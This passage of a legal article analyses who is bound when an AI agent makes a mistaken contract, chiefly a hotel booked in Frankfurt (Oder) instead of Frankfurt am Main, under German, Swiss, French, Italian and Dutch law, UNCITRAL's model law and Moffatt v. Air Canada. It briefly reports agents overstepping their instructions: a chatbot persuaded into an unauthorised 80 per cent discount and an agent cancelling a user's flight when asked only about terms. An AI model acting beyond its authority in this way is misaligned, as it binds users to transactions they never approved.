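Comparing an AI agent to a human representative has odd consequences when the AI agent oversteps. A representative can bind the principal only within his authority, and the extent of that authority depends on how one reads his instructions. Under § 177 of the German Civil Code, a contract he makes without authority binds the principal only if the principal ratifies it. The other party can demand that the principal say whether he ratifies the contract, and silence for two weeks after that counts as a refusal.

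Under § 179, the other party can then choose whether a representative who cannot prove his authority must perform the contract himself or pay damages for the lost bargain. If the representative did not know that he lacked authority, he owes only the reliance loss, up to the value of the bargain. He owes nothing if the other party knew or should have known that he had no authority.

These two rules belong together. The principal can refuse the contract because the other party can sue the representative instead. But an AI agent cannot pay damages, because only persons can have assets, as Wenger and Oehri point out about the corresponding Swiss rule. If a court treated the Frankfurt agent as an unauthorised representative, the user could refuse the room, and the hotel would have a claim only against a program. He could also ratify the mistaken bookings that suited him and refuse the rest. Under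 the tool view, a German user may also be able to avoid the contract, but he would then normally owe the hotel its reliance loss, whereas he would owe nothing as the principal of an unauthorised program.

A court might try to hold the provider liable under § 179 in place of the agent. But the provider did not claim to act in the user's name, and the hotel may never have heard of the provider, so making the provider pay would require a new rule.

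### Apparent authority

A principal sometimes has to honour a contract he did not authorise, because he gave the other party reason to believe the representative had authority. Lawyers in common-law countries call this apparent authority. It depends on what the principal showed the other party, whereas actual authority depends on what he told the representative. German courts similarly hold a principal liable if he knows that someone is acting for him and lets it happen. They may also hold him liable if he does not know but could have found out and prevented it with ordinary care, though usually only when the conduct has gone on for some time.

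The doctrine suits businesses that use chatbots to deal with customers. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small British firm whose chatbot issued a code for 80 per cent off, although it had no permission to grant discounts. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer that much. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds and paid a deposit. The ordering system had rejected the code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

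Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally stand by what their chatbots promise, because businesses choose and supervise the chatbots, while customers can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. Some object that such liability would slow innovation, but she replies that the law shouldn't subsidise innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers. Her argument is convincing when a customer asks a question and gets a plausible answer. It gives little support to the British customer, because anyone who needs an hour to talk a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount has good reason to doubt that the shop agreed to it.

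The hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) would find apparent authority less useful. The form carried the user's name, so the hotel thought it was dealing with the user himself, not with someone authorised to act for him. German courts apply the rules on representation by analogy when one person acts under another's name, and the hotel could argue that the user created the appearance by giving the agent his name and card. But one booking through a new agent would hardly count as conduct that had gone on for some time.

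### The agent and the blank form

The blank-form comparison treats using an agent like signing a blank form and letting someone else fill it in. German courts generally hold the signer to the completed text. On the usual view, he cannot avoid it merely because the other person filled it in wrongly, since he accepted that risk when he signed. This comparison is therefore harsher on users than the tool view, as the user would owe the hotel €380 and could not withdraw on the ground that the agent had picked the wrong town.

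Kianicka rejects this comparison too, and Wenger and Oehri find his arguments understandable. An agent's user signs nothing, although giving the agent a card and a password comes close, because it can then send a hotel what looks like the user's order. A more serious difference is that someone who signs a blank form usually knows what kind of document it will become, such as a guarantee. A general-purpose agent with a card can book a hotel, subscribe to a magazine or cancel a flight, so it is harder to say which risks its user accepted.

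Kianicka would base the user's liability directly on the appearance of a declaration. The counterparty must have believed in good faith that one was made, and the user must be answerable for that impression. Kianicka thinks the user is answerable because he put the agent to work and it operates within his sphere of control. The counterparty can then demand performance as though the declaration were real. Canaris, whose theory Kianicka builds on, had reserved this strong remedy for special situations.

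Wenger and Oehri call the solution elegant but doubt that it can be relied on so widely. If agents come to make a large share of everyday contracts, a liability that courts and scholars developed for exceptional cases would become the normal way of contracting. They add that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court has not consistently granted performance in such cases. The hotel may not care whether it receives €380 under a contract or because of an appearance. This matters more to the user, because a person who is merely liable for an appearance may be unable to insist on the contract when he does want the room.

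### Should agents have partial legal capacity?

An AI agent cannot be a representative in law because it lacks legal capacity, so some writers would grant it that capacity. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed in 2018 that autonomous software should have partial legal capacity, which would let it make declarations as a representative without becoming a full legal person. Roman law offers a loose precedent, since a slave had no legal personality but could make contracts for which his master was liable, often up to the value of a fund the master had set aside for him.

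Kern reports that a United Arab Emirates law on trading by modern technological means gives such means legal capacity and makes the business owner accountable and liable for what they do. Since the owner is responsible anyway, the legal capacity seems to add little beyond removing doubts about whether contracts made by the technology are valid.

Another idea is to have the agent act through a company. Shawn Bayern and colleagues have argued that the laws of several American states would let software control a limited liability company, which could then own assets and make contracts. Wenger and Oehri conclude that this would not work in Switzerland, where only human beings can sit on a company's board. Swiss law calls for managers with personal abilities and responsibility, and it disfavors arrangements that limit the liability of whoever is in charge.

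Capacity alone would not fix § 179 either, because an agent that can owe money may still have none. Somebody would have to pay for a fund or insurance. A legislator could equally require the provider or the user to insure the agent without making it a legal person. It is also unclear what that person would be. The same model may work for a million users at once, with a separate memory for each, and an update can change how it behaves for all of them overnight. A hotel that wanted to sue "the agent" would have to say whether it meant the model, the copy that served this user or the session in which the booking was made.

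Teubner's proposal is more modest than full personhood, and it naturally explains how an agent can choose for its user. But it changes little in practice if the user remains liable for the agent, and if the user is not liable, the counterparty has no one to collect from.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies would benefit if AI agents were responsible for their own statements, and Air Canada came close to claiming that its chatbot was. The case was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and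 back at full fare and applied in time. The airline refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all of it, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

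The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for careless false information and does not depend on a contract, so it does not prove that a chatbot's promises bind the company. Rivers did not ask whether the chatbot had made a declaration for Air Canada. He aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false information. Because he measured the loss by the difference between the fares, the sum was much the same as if the airline had kept the chatbot's promise.

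The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not submit them, so a company that did might have had a defence. The decision does not bind other courts, though its reasoning on the "separate entity" argument is hard to fault. The decision is less useful for the Frankfurt booking, where the user's agent ordered the wrong room but told the hotel nothing false.

### Who answers for an automated system?

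Legislators can avoid most of these comparisons by naming the person to whom an agent's actions belong. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission for international trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024, with a guide for states that want to enact it. The text has no force until a state does so. Article 5 prevents a court from treating a contract as invalid solely because no human being reviewed the steps that led to it. Article 7 deals with attribution, which means treating the output of an automated system as the act of a particular person. It has four rules:

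1. Between the parties to a contract, a procedure that they have agreed on decides. They may have agreed on it in a framework contract or by accepting the rules of a platform.
2. If there is no such procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other rules of law continue to govern the consequences of attribution.

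The guide's second rule attributes the action to the person with the strongest link to it, judged from the outside. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited from the action, the purpose of the contract, and the customs of the trade. The person need not know about the system's individual steps, and a court need not find out what the person was actually thinking.

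In the Frankfurt case, the user and the hotel have not agreed on a procedure. If both had accepted a booking platform's terms that treat every order from a customer's account as the customer's, those terms would decide. The provider controlled most of the parameters, but the user set the agent to work on this trip and would have slept in the room. He is very probably the person who used the system, and he can't object that he didn't expect a booking in Frankfurt (Oder).

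The words "for that purpose" could matter more in the reported case of the user whose agent cancelled his flight after he asked about the cancellation terms. He used the agent to get information, so he can argue that cancelling was not the purpose. This is a different objection from saying that the result was unexpected. The airline would answer that he used the agent to manage his travel, which is a sufficient purpose. The article does not settle how broadly a court should define the purpose.

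### Why attribution is not liability

Attribution under article 7 only identifies the person behind the output, so that nobody can attribute it to the system itself. It leaves open whether the contract is valid, whether that person can avoid it and who must pay damages, although a court will usually have to settle attribution first. The guide gives a practical reason for this limit. Earlier UNCITRAL texts were written for parties who programmed or operated their own systems, or had someone do it for them. Today parties often use third-party systems that they can hardly control. The Model Law therefore does not affect any claim a user may have against the provider.

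The separation also lets each country keep its own contract law, including its rules on mistake and representation. (An optional article 8 adds a limit for surprises that the other side knew or should have known about.) The drawback is that two countries can enact the same article 7 and still reach different results on whether the user has to pay.

The drafters considered a further rule on state of mind. Contract law often depends on what a party intended or knew, which is unclear when a system without a mind of its own acted. One suggestion was to infer the party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The drafters dropped the rule because national requirements and the situations in which they apply vary too much, and left the matter to judges.

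That was probably wise, because the suggestion suits a firm that has programmed its own trading system much better than it suits the user of a purchased agent. The design of the Frankfurt agent is some evidence of what the provider intended. A judge would have to look at the instruction, the settings the user chose and perhaps earlier conversations to determine what the user intended.

The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 does less. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Its § 14, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Section 14*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when the individual clicks a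 button that they know will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

Section 14 thus answers the objection that no person was involved, but it does not specify whose contract it is. The drafters held that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, which is close to the tool view despite the word "agent". In 1999 the same business often did both. Today the provider programs the agent and the user runs it, so the drafters' explanation attributes the intention to both. Article 7 of the Model Law resolves this by attributing the agent's actions to the user. Neither text specifies what a court should do when an agent goes beyond its instruction. The American act leaves that to the general law of mistake, apart from a special rule in § 10 for certain errors in electronic messages.

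### Reading a message that no human has read

Once a message counts as the user's, a court still has to decide what it means. This can be difficult if the hotel also uses software and no human reads the booking before the confirmation goes out. The Bundesgerichtshof considered such a case in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (X ZR 37/12, 16 October 2012).

In September 2009 a man booked return flights for two people from Dresden to Larnaca, Cyprus, on an airline's website. He gave his own name for the first passenger. For the second he typed "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") as both first name and surname. A notice on the form warned that customers could not change a name after booking and that the name had to match the passenger's identity document. The airline's system accepted the entry, sent a confirmation that included a "Mr. Noch unbekannt", and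 collected €365.42 for both passengers. When he phoned to supply the name, the airline refused to add it and offered only to let him cancel and rebook. He flew alone and sued for a refund of the second fare and for compensation for denied boarding.

The appeal court thought that the airline could take "noch unbekannt" for a passenger's name, roughly as its computer had done. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, holding that the person or company using a computer system makes and receives the declarations, not the system. The entry therefore had to be read as a human recipient could understand it in good faith and in light of common practice, not as the system would probably interpret and process it. A human reader would have seen that the words were not a name and that the customer wanted to name his companion later. The airline had to accept that reading even though it had decided against installing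 a name check because of the cost.

The same test then worked against the customer. He had read, or could have read, that the airline did not allow later changes, so he had no reason to take an automatic confirmation for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" as the airline's agreement to an exception. The two sides had not agreed on who would fly, so there was no contract for the second seat. The airline had to return €182.71, but it owed no compensation for denied boarding, because that requires a confirmed booking. The court noted that the airline might have had a claim of its own if the entry had made it lose another booking or incur expenses, but the airline had shown neither.

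Under the decision, a company cannot rely on its system's failure to detect what an employee would have noticed, and a customer cannot treat the lack of an automated objection as consent. The test is harder to apply when two programs exchange data in a format that few people can read. A court would then presumably have to imagine a reader who knows the format, or an expert who can translate it.

The court's approach could have changed the outcome of the Frankfurt (Oder) booking if the agent had passed on more of what it knew. If it had written "close to the trade fair, please" in the field for special requests, the hotel's system would probably still have confirmed the booking. But a receptionist would have suspected that the guest had the wrong town, and the hotel would have had to accept a receptionist's reading of the form. The agent sent only two dates, a name and a card, which a receptionist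 would have understood exactly as the system did.

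## Which mistakes let the user withdraw?

If the booking counts as the user's declaration, he owes the hotel €380 unless he can avoid the contract. The German Civil Code has the most fully developed rules on when he can, in §§ 119 to 122 (available in English in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*). They allow avoidance for some mistakes but not for others. The drafters had to deal with the telegraph, an earlier technology that was fast, popular and prone to error.

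### Which mistakes count in Germany?

Suppose a buyer telephones a dealer and orders "five gross" of eggs. A gross is 144, so the dealer brings 720 eggs and wants €108. The buyer needed only 360. Rüfner, in *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I*, uses this case to teach the slip in making a declaration, in which a person says, writes or clicks something he did not mean to. The same order could come from a mistake about content. A buyer who thinks that a gross is 72 says the words he means to, but they don't mean what he thinks. § 119(1) covers both mistakes and lets the buyer avoid the order if he would not have placed it had he known the facts and judged the matter sensibly.

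Under § 119(2), a mistake about a quality of a person or thing also counts if people in ordinary dealings regard that quality as significant. An heir who sells a painting as a copy and then learns that it is an original can rely on this rule. A thing's price is not one of its qualities, but the facts that determine the price, such as age, material or location, can be. A guest who finds the same room cheaper elsewhere therefore has to keep his booking, but a guest who was wrong about which town the room is in may be able to avoid it.

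Haferkamp (2008), in *Der Kölner Telegrafenfall*, traces § 120, the rule on garbled messages, to a case of 1856. Oppenheim, a bank in Cologne, telegraphed the firm of Weiller in Frankfurt am Main to buy 1,000 Austrian bank shares, but a telegraph employee in Frankfurt wrote "sell". Weiller sold, then had to buy the shares back, and lost 67,198 gulden. The employee was plainly at fault, but Prussia and the other states that ran the telegraph had excluded liability for such errors the year before. The loss therefore had to fall on either Oppenheim or Weiller, though neither had done anything obviously wrong.

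The court in Cologne found that there was no contract but still made Oppenheim pay, reasoning that anyone who used such an unreliable means of communication had to answer for its errors. German jurists argued about the decision for decades. Nearly all agreed that Oppenheim should pay, but they disagreed about why. The code's drafters settled on a compromise that lets the sender withdraw the garbled message but requires the sender to compensate the recipient for losses from relying on it, even if the sender was not careless.

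A mistake in motive, by contrast, does not normally let the user withdraw. Universität Trier gives the example of a buyer who orders 60 eggs in early March for delivery on Saturday 26 April because he believes the next day is Easter Sunday. Easter is in fact a week earlier. He has to take the eggs, because he ordered what he meant to order and only his reason was wrong. Justiz NRW (2010) gives the example of someone who buys a new alarm clock and then finds that the old one works with new batteries. The same rule applies to calculation errors that a seller keeps to himself. A builder who adds up his costs wrongly and quotes the resulting total cannot normally withdraw, because he meant to quote that price.

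The rule is harsh but sensible, because a dealer cannot know why his customer wants eggs, and almost anyone who regrets a purchase can name a mistaken reason for it. Strictly speaking, the heir who misjudged the painting was also wrong about a reason for selling, so § 119(2) is an exception to the rule, and courts have to limit it so that it doesn't cover every mistaken reason.

Some misunderstandings prevent a contract from forming, so there is nothing to avoid. In a case translated by the University of Texas School of Law, two merchants exchanged telegrams about tartaric acid. Their words seemed to match, but each meant them in a different sense, and the court held that there was no contract. It blamed both for expressing themselves unclearly, "doubtless to save words". Agents that exchange very short messages could have the same problem, but the user's agent and the hotel did not, because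 the booking form was clear despite being short.

### What avoidance costs

Under § 121, the mistaken party must act without culpable delay once he actually knows of the mistake, and in any case within ten years. A user who skims the confirmation and notices the word "Oder" only at the railway station can therefore still be in time. The German e-commerce association bevh puts the practical upper limit at about 14 days from discovering the mistake, and the savings bank that guaranteed a debt by accident waited 15 days and lost its case.

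The user need not use the word "avoid". In a dispute about generators that an online shop had priced far too low, the lower court accepted "stornieren" (to cancel) because the shop had also mentioned a "system error". The case later reached the appeal court OLG Düsseldorf. A hotel guest would be wise to explain the mistake too, because the hotel may otherwise read "I cancel" as an attempt to use a cancellation right that the non-refundable rate excludes.

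An avoided contract counts as void from the start (§ 142), but the party who avoids it has to pay the other side's reliance loss (§ 122). Suppose the hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) accepted the user's booking at €380 and then turned away another guest who would have paid €350. The user then avoids the contract, and the hotel lets the room to a late arrival for €200.

- The reliance loss compares the hotel's position with the one it would have had if it had never trusted the booking. It would have earned €350 and has earned €200, so it has lost €150.
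- The expectation loss compares its position with the one it would have had if the booking had been good. It would have earned €380 and has earned €200, so it has lost €180.

Under § 122, the hotel can recover its reliance loss, but never more than its expectation loss. The user therefore pays €150. If the hotel has already charged his card, it refunds €230. The table below adds two variations and ignores cleaning and other costs that the hotel saves.

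| Other guest | Room finally let for | Reliance loss | Expectation loss | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned away at €350 | €200 | €150 | €180 | €150 |
| Turned away at €400 | €200 | €200 | €180 | €180 |
| None | Stays empty | €0 | €380 | €0 |

In the variation with the €400 guest, the cap prevents the hotel from gaining more from the avoidance than it would have from the booking. The more important case is the one where nobody else wanted the room. The hotel then lost nothing by trusting the form, so the user can withdraw without owing anything.

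This makes the right to avoid worth very different amounts. A user who stayed bound would owe €380, but under German tenancy law (§ 537) the hotel would have to credit him with the €200 from the late arrival. He would end up €180 out of pocket instead of €150, so avoidance saves him €30. With an empty room it saves him the full €380. A fair in one Frankfurt probably does little to fill hotels in the other, so the user has good reason to care whether his mistake is of the right kind. (He also owes nothing if the hotel knew of the mistake or should have known.)

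### A laptop for €245

On 26 January 2005 the Bundesgerichtshof applied these rules to a software error (VIII ZR 79/04; facts from Ackermann 2013). An employee of an online shop set the price of a laptop at €2,650 and entered it correctly in the shop's inventory system. A program then copied the entry to the website's product database and changed the price to €245. A customer ordered at that price. The shop's system confirmed receipt of the order and then e-mailed the customer that the shipping department was processing it. A few days later the laptop arrived with an invoice for €245.

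The court regarded the web page as an invitation to make offers, the order as the offer and the second e-mail as the acceptance. It allowed the seller to avoid the contract. The employee had typed the right price, but a program garbled it on the way to the page. The judges saw no difference between this and a person mistyping the price, and they cited § 120 in support. They held that the error "continued to have effect" when the seller accepted the order.

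Ackermann approves of the result but finds that phrase oddly vague. The acceptance went out automatically, and whoever ran the ordering system probably had no idea what this laptop was supposed to cost, so they couldn't have been wrong about it. Ackermann thinks the court had, without noticing, attributed to the seller a mistake from an earlier stage. He defends this with a principle of neutrality, under which a firm that divides the making of a declaration among several people and machines should be no worse or better off than a single person who does everything himself. A sole trader whose software garbled his price could avoid the sale, so the firm can too. But if dividing the work itself creates a risk of error, as when clerks copy from one another in turn, the firm should not be able to pass that risk on to its customers.

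Ackermann builds on work by his teacher, Wulf-Henning Roth, but uses a different test for when a helper's mistake counts. Roth counts it only if the helper had the task of shaping the content of the particular transaction. An employee who prices a laptop for whoever may come along has no such task, so under Roth's test the seller probably could not have withdrawn. For Ackermann, the helper's mistake should count if nobody later in the process could still have made a relevant mistake on the same point.

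The laptop seller would probably have lost if its program had computed a price correctly from wrong data. Suppose the program adds 10 per cent to the purchase price, but the purchase price is entered as €220 instead of €2,400. The shop then offers the laptop at €242, which is the correct result for that figure and the price the shop had decided to charge. Only the data behind the price is wrong, which makes this a mistake in calculation.

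In OLG Hamm (1993), an appeal court drew this line in an insurance case. A clerk had to enter a widow's policy in about 240 data fields on 49 screen pages, and typed the final lump sum of 3,098 DM into the field for the yearly annuity. The new certificate promised her 3,099 DM a year instead of 800. The insurer put the capital value at more than 47,000 DM, when by its own calculation it should have been about 4,200. The insurer could avoid the contract because the wrong figure had gone into the certificate unaltered. If it had only used the figure in an internal calculation and offered her the result, the mistake would not have let it avoid the contract. The court looked to the ideas and intentions of the person who made the last "human decision", here the clerk at the keyboard.

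Whether a typing error counts thus depends on whether the mistyped number itself appears in the declaration or first goes through a formula. The customer sees the same absurd price either way, so it is hard to argue that he deserves more protection in one case than the other. The distinction is useful mainly because it stops sellers from reopening every price they miscalculated.

On 30 June 2009, the Bundesgerichtshof decided a case about gold warrants, securities whose payout depended on a ratio. The ratio for gold should have been 0.1, but the issuer's trader forgot to enter it. Staff at another firm, to which he had sent the data, filled in 1, the ratio for silver, which multiplied the issuer's obligation by ten. The court held that the issuer could not avoid the warrants' terms, because the staff had entered the number they intended to enter and their confusion of gold with silver was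 a mistake in motive.

### Did the agent garble the booking or decide on it?

The booking for the wrong Frankfurt could be like either the laptop case or the gold warrants case. The user can avoid it if the language model garbled his message, as the shop's program did, but not if the model made a decision on a false basis, as the staff did when they mistook gold for silver.

There is a good case for treating this mistake as a faulty transmission. The words "for the trade fair" fixed the town, but the form that reached the hotel named a different one, and no human touched the message in between. The user knows as little about what happened in the model as the sender of a telegram knew about what happened on the line. The hotel is in Weiller's position and recovers its reliance loss, as the drafters of the code provided for people like Weiller.

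But the telegraph employee had a word to copy and the shop's program had a number, whereas the user gave his agent no hotel, rate or room type, so the model supplied most of what the form contained. Perhaps the agent searched for the fair, found a page about an event in Frankfurt (Oder) and then looked for a room there. In that case the form correctly records the agent's choice, and the error lies in its reasons for that choice. A human assistant who reasoned that way would have made a mistake in motive.

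The test from Hamm suggests that the user can avoid the booking, because the last human decision was his instruction and he had Frankfurt am Main in mind when he gave it. This does not settle the question, because the court developed the test for a figure that passed into the document unaltered, whereas an agent reworks nearly everything it receives.

A more promising test is what the user believed about the booking. German courts let someone who signed a document without reading it avoid it if he had a definite but wrong idea of what it said, but not if he had no idea at all. The same reasoning would apply to Amazon's Dash Button, a small device that ordered a fixed product when pressed. Wenger and Oehri point out that its owner saw the price and quantity when he set it up, but not when he pressed it. If he pressed it believing that the old price still applied, he had a definite but wrong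 idea of his order.

A court could therefore go through the booking form item by item. The user had fixed the town, the dates and the upper price limit. Where the form departs from one of these, he has declared something other than what he believed he was declaring, and he should be able to avoid the booking. He had left open the hotel, the floor and whether the rate was refundable. If the agent chose badly on one of those, the user still got the kind of booking he asked for and should be bound by it. On this approach he can avoid the room in Frankfurt (Oder) but could not avoid a noisy room across the road from the fair.

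This fits Ackermann's demand that the division of labour should bring no disadvantage, since a user who had clicked on the wrong Frankfurt himself could normally avoid the booking. The other half of his principle is harder to reconcile with withdrawal. A language model can make mistakes that no person at a keyboard would, so a user who chooses to work through one arguably creates a new risk, like the firm with its row of copying clerks. This objection is weak here, because people also pick the wrong town from a list. It is stronger where an agent makes a purchase with no basis in the user's instructions. Even then the hotel is compensated for its reliance loss, so it loses only the profit on a booking that its guest never wanted.

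### Should the agent's own error decide?

Ismayilzada instead examines the AI system's own error. He thinks the few existing court decisions and articles mostly concern automated systems, such as the laptop shop's, and are a poor guide to systems that make their own choices. He checks Ernst Zitelmann's 1879 classification of legal mistakes, which is based on the psychological steps from a wish to an act, against modern psychology. He concludes that research on human error offers a plausible way to classify mistakes in contracts. Psychologists commonly distinguish errors in carrying out a good plan from errors in the plan itself, which is close to the code's distinction between a slip and a mistake in motive.

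He then compares how people and contracting AI systems reach decisions and what errors occur along the way. On that basis, he proposes a common framework for German and English law that extends the existing doctrine of mistake to errors made by AI and lets each legal system adapt it. He relies on explainable AI, a set of techniques for explaining a system's output, to make the framework workable in practice.

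This approach is attractive because it would give users of agents the same protection as people who act for themselves, but the user's mistake may be hard to prove. Ismayilzada considered literature and cases up to December 2021, before language models began to book hotels with their users' cards. A model asked why it chose a hotel gives a plausible account that may have little to do with how it made the choice. A log may show that the agent searched for rooms in Frankfurt (Oder) without showing why. The user has to prove his mistake to avoid the contract, and he will often be unable to prove which step inside the model failed. He would need only two documents to compare his instruction with the form.

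Software may also be unable to make a mistake in the legal sense. Universität Heidelberg's *Konsens ohne Willen?* (2024), a lecture abstract, describes contracts as traditionally the domain of the human will and suggests that agents could bring a paradigm shift because, unlike people, they are not driven by a will. A mistake under § 119(1) is a mismatch between what someone wanted and what they declared. If the agent wants nothing, a judge has to compare the declaration with what the user wanted.

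German writers have not settled the matter. Lehrhuber's *Der elektronische Agent* (2025) describes delegating decisions to autonomous systems as a balance between freedom of contract and regard for the legitimate interests of third parties. Letting the user avoid the contract but compensate the hotel serves both rather well, since it releases the user and protects the hotel's trust in the contract. Schreiber and Espildora Schaepe (2026), who write for companies that want to use such agents, list among the legal pitfalls the question of which rules apply when an AI system concludes contracts by itself.

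### The six failures under the four pictures

The user's right to withdraw depends largely on whether a court sees the agent as a tool, a messenger, a representative or someone who fills in a blank form. The table shows whether a German user could probably avoid the booking in each case. It separates the user's own slips from their false beliefs because the code treats them differently.

| What went wrong | Tool | Messenger | Representative | Blank form |
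|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user types May instead of March | Yes | Yes | Yes, by analogy with § 166(2) | Doubtful |
| The user is wrong about the dates of the fair | No | No | No | No |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Yes, if he had a definite idea | Yes, § 120 | No, if the agent's reading was reasonable | No |
| The agent misreads a clear instruction | Disputed; yes for items he had fixed | Yes, § 120 | No need: no contract without ratification | No |
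| The agent relies on false data about the hotel's location | Probably | Poor fit, as a messenger chooses nothing | Probably, §§ 119(2) and 166(1) | No |
| The date changes on its way | Yes | Yes, § 120 | Yes | Only if the form was already complete |
| The hotel deceives the agent | Probably, § 123 | Probably, § 123 | Yes, § 123 | Probably, § 123 |

A user who has the wrong dates for the fair is in the same position as the man with the Easter eggs, and no theory about the agent lets him withdraw. The blank-form theory protects users least, because a person who signs a blank form takes the risk of a wrong entry.

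The column on representatives is based on § 166. Under its first paragraph, where a defect of intention or someone's knowledge matters, the representative's state of mind counts rather than the principal's. This makes sense for human representatives. If a travel agent confuses two hotels, the customer can avoid the booking because the travel agent made the choice. With software, a judge would have to treat the AI agent's searches and the pages it retrieved as a substitute for a state of mind. This works tolerably well if the AI agent took the hotel's address from a faulty directory, since the judge can see from the log that it proceeded as if the hotel were near the fair. But a judge who holds that software has no state of mind would also find no mistake, and the user would lose a right he would have had with a human travel agent.

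The second paragraph of § 166 softens this rule. A principal who gave specific instructions cannot rely on his representative's ignorance of something he knew himself. Most German authors apply the idea by analogy, with some distinctions, to a principal whose own mistake shaped the instruction. A user who typed May by mistake could then avoid the booking, even though the agent made no mistake in booking May. Ackermann sees the analogy as one more case in which the law attributes a mistake from an earlier stage. An AI agent's work nearly always begins with an instruction, so for such agents the exception would matter more than the rule.

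An agent that misreads an instruction can also cancel something the user wanted to keep. Instinct's agent reportedly cancelled a user's flight. Suppose the airline treats that cancellation as the user's own declaration. If he avoids it, it counts as void from the start and his ticket is valid again. He then owes the airline whatever it lost by relying on the cancellation, which may be nothing if the seat is still free.

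Under § 123, a deceived party can avoid the contract within a year of discovering the fraud and owes no compensation under § 122. A user who never saw the hotel's false advertisement was not deceived in person, so the comparison of the agent to a tool fits less well here. Even so, a court would hardly let a hotel keep a booking it obtained by lying to a program. If the lie came from a third party, such as a directory that sells false listings, the user can avoid the booking for deception only if the hotel knew or should have known of the lie. Otherwise he has to fall back on § 119 and compensate the hotel for its reliance.

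### Switzerland and France

The Swiss federal justice office, the Bundesamt für Justiz, has concluded that existing Swiss law applies to AI in full, so Swiss lawyers would begin with the ordinary Code of Obligations. Under the code, a contract does not bind a party who made it in fundamental error. Article 24 counts an error as fundamental if the party meant a different contract, a different thing or a substantially different price. A mistake in motive counts only if it concerns facts that the party could in good faith regard as a necessary basis of the contract. Simple errors of arithmetic lead only to a correction. Under article 27 (in English in Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, 1911), the rules on error also apply when a messenger or other intermediary communicates an offer or acceptance incorrectly.

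The user in Frankfurt would have a fair chance of withdrawing under these rules, because a room in another town is arguably a different thing. He would have a year from discovering the error to do so. But article 25 bars him from relying on the error in bad faith, and he would have to accept the contract he had meant to make if the hotel offered it. A hotel with a sister hotel near the fair might do that.

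Swiss and German law differ more on compensation. Under article 26 the mistaken party pays only if the error was due to his own negligence, although a judge may then award more than the reliance loss where fairness requires it. A Swiss user who wrote a clear instruction could argue that he does not owe the hotel even the €150. The hotel would reply that he was careless to let an agent buy a non-refundable room unchecked. This dispute does not arise under German law because liability under § 122 does not depend on fault.

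Under articles 1130 to 1136 of the French Civil Code, an error makes a contract voidable if it concerns an essential quality of what either side is to provide and if, without it, the mistaken party would not have agreed or would have agreed only on substantially different terms. Essential qualities are those that the parties expressly or tacitly agreed on. An error about the other party counts only in contracts that depend on who that party is, and an error about a mere motive counts only if the parties expressly made that motive a decisive element of their consent. Inexcusable errors and mere misjudgements of value do not count. French law has no counterpart to the German list of slips and garbled messages.

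That standard is hard for the user to meet. The hotel promised a room in Frankfurt (Oder) and can provide one, and nobody told it about the fair. His better argument is that the two sides never agreed on the same thing, which French writers treat as an obstacle to any contract. In 1856 the judges in Cologne, applying the French law then in force in the Rhineland, accepted much the same argument but still made Oppenheim pay for the damage under the general rule on fault.

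## Does it matter what the other side knew?

Under the German, Swiss and French rules, whether the user can get out of the booking depends mainly on the kind of mistake he made. The hotel's knowledge matters later, for example when a court decides whether he owes the hotel compensation. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands, England and the United States give much more weight to what the hotel knew and did. The user has a good chance of withdrawing if the hotel knew of the mistake, should have noticed it or caused it. Otherwise the hotel can usually hold him to the booking.

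### Mistakes that the other side could see

Under article 1428 of the Italian Civil Code, a party can annul a contract for a mistake that is essential and that the other party could recognise. Essential mistakes include those about the identity of what the other party is to provide (article 1429). A mistake is recognisable if a person of normal diligence could have noticed it from the content of the contract, the circumstances or the kind of people involved (article 1431). Article 1433 extends these rules to slips and garbled messages. A calculation error normally leads only to a correction (article 1430). The other party can prevent annulment by offering in time to perform the contract as the mistaken party meant it (article 1432).

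Booking a room in the wrong town is very probably an essential mistake. But the hotel in Frankfurt (Oder) received only two dates, a name and a card, and could not have found out about the trade fair however diligent it was. In Italy the user would therefore owe the full €380, whereas a German court that let him avoid the booking would make him pay no more than the hotel's reliance loss. The Italian rule protects the hotel's whole bargain, which is harsh if the room would have stood empty anyway.

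Article 6:228 of the Dutch Civil Code lets a mistaken party withdraw from a contract if the other party's information caused the mistake, if the other party knew or should have known of the mistake and ought to have spoken up, or if both parties made the same mistake. The mistaken party must also show that he would not have made the contract if he had known the facts. He cannot withdraw if the mistake concerned only the future or if he ought to bear the risk of it.

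The Dutch article on mistake protects people who relied on honest but wrong information. The German rules on mistake have no separate ground for this. Suppose the hotel advertises itself as "five minutes from the fair" and innocently means a local craft fair. If the agent booked because of that line, a Dutch court could release the user without making him compensate the hotel. The article is less useful if the agent simply entered the wrong town, because Dutch lawyers would treat that as a gap between intention and declaration, and the hotel's reasonable understanding of the form would prevail.

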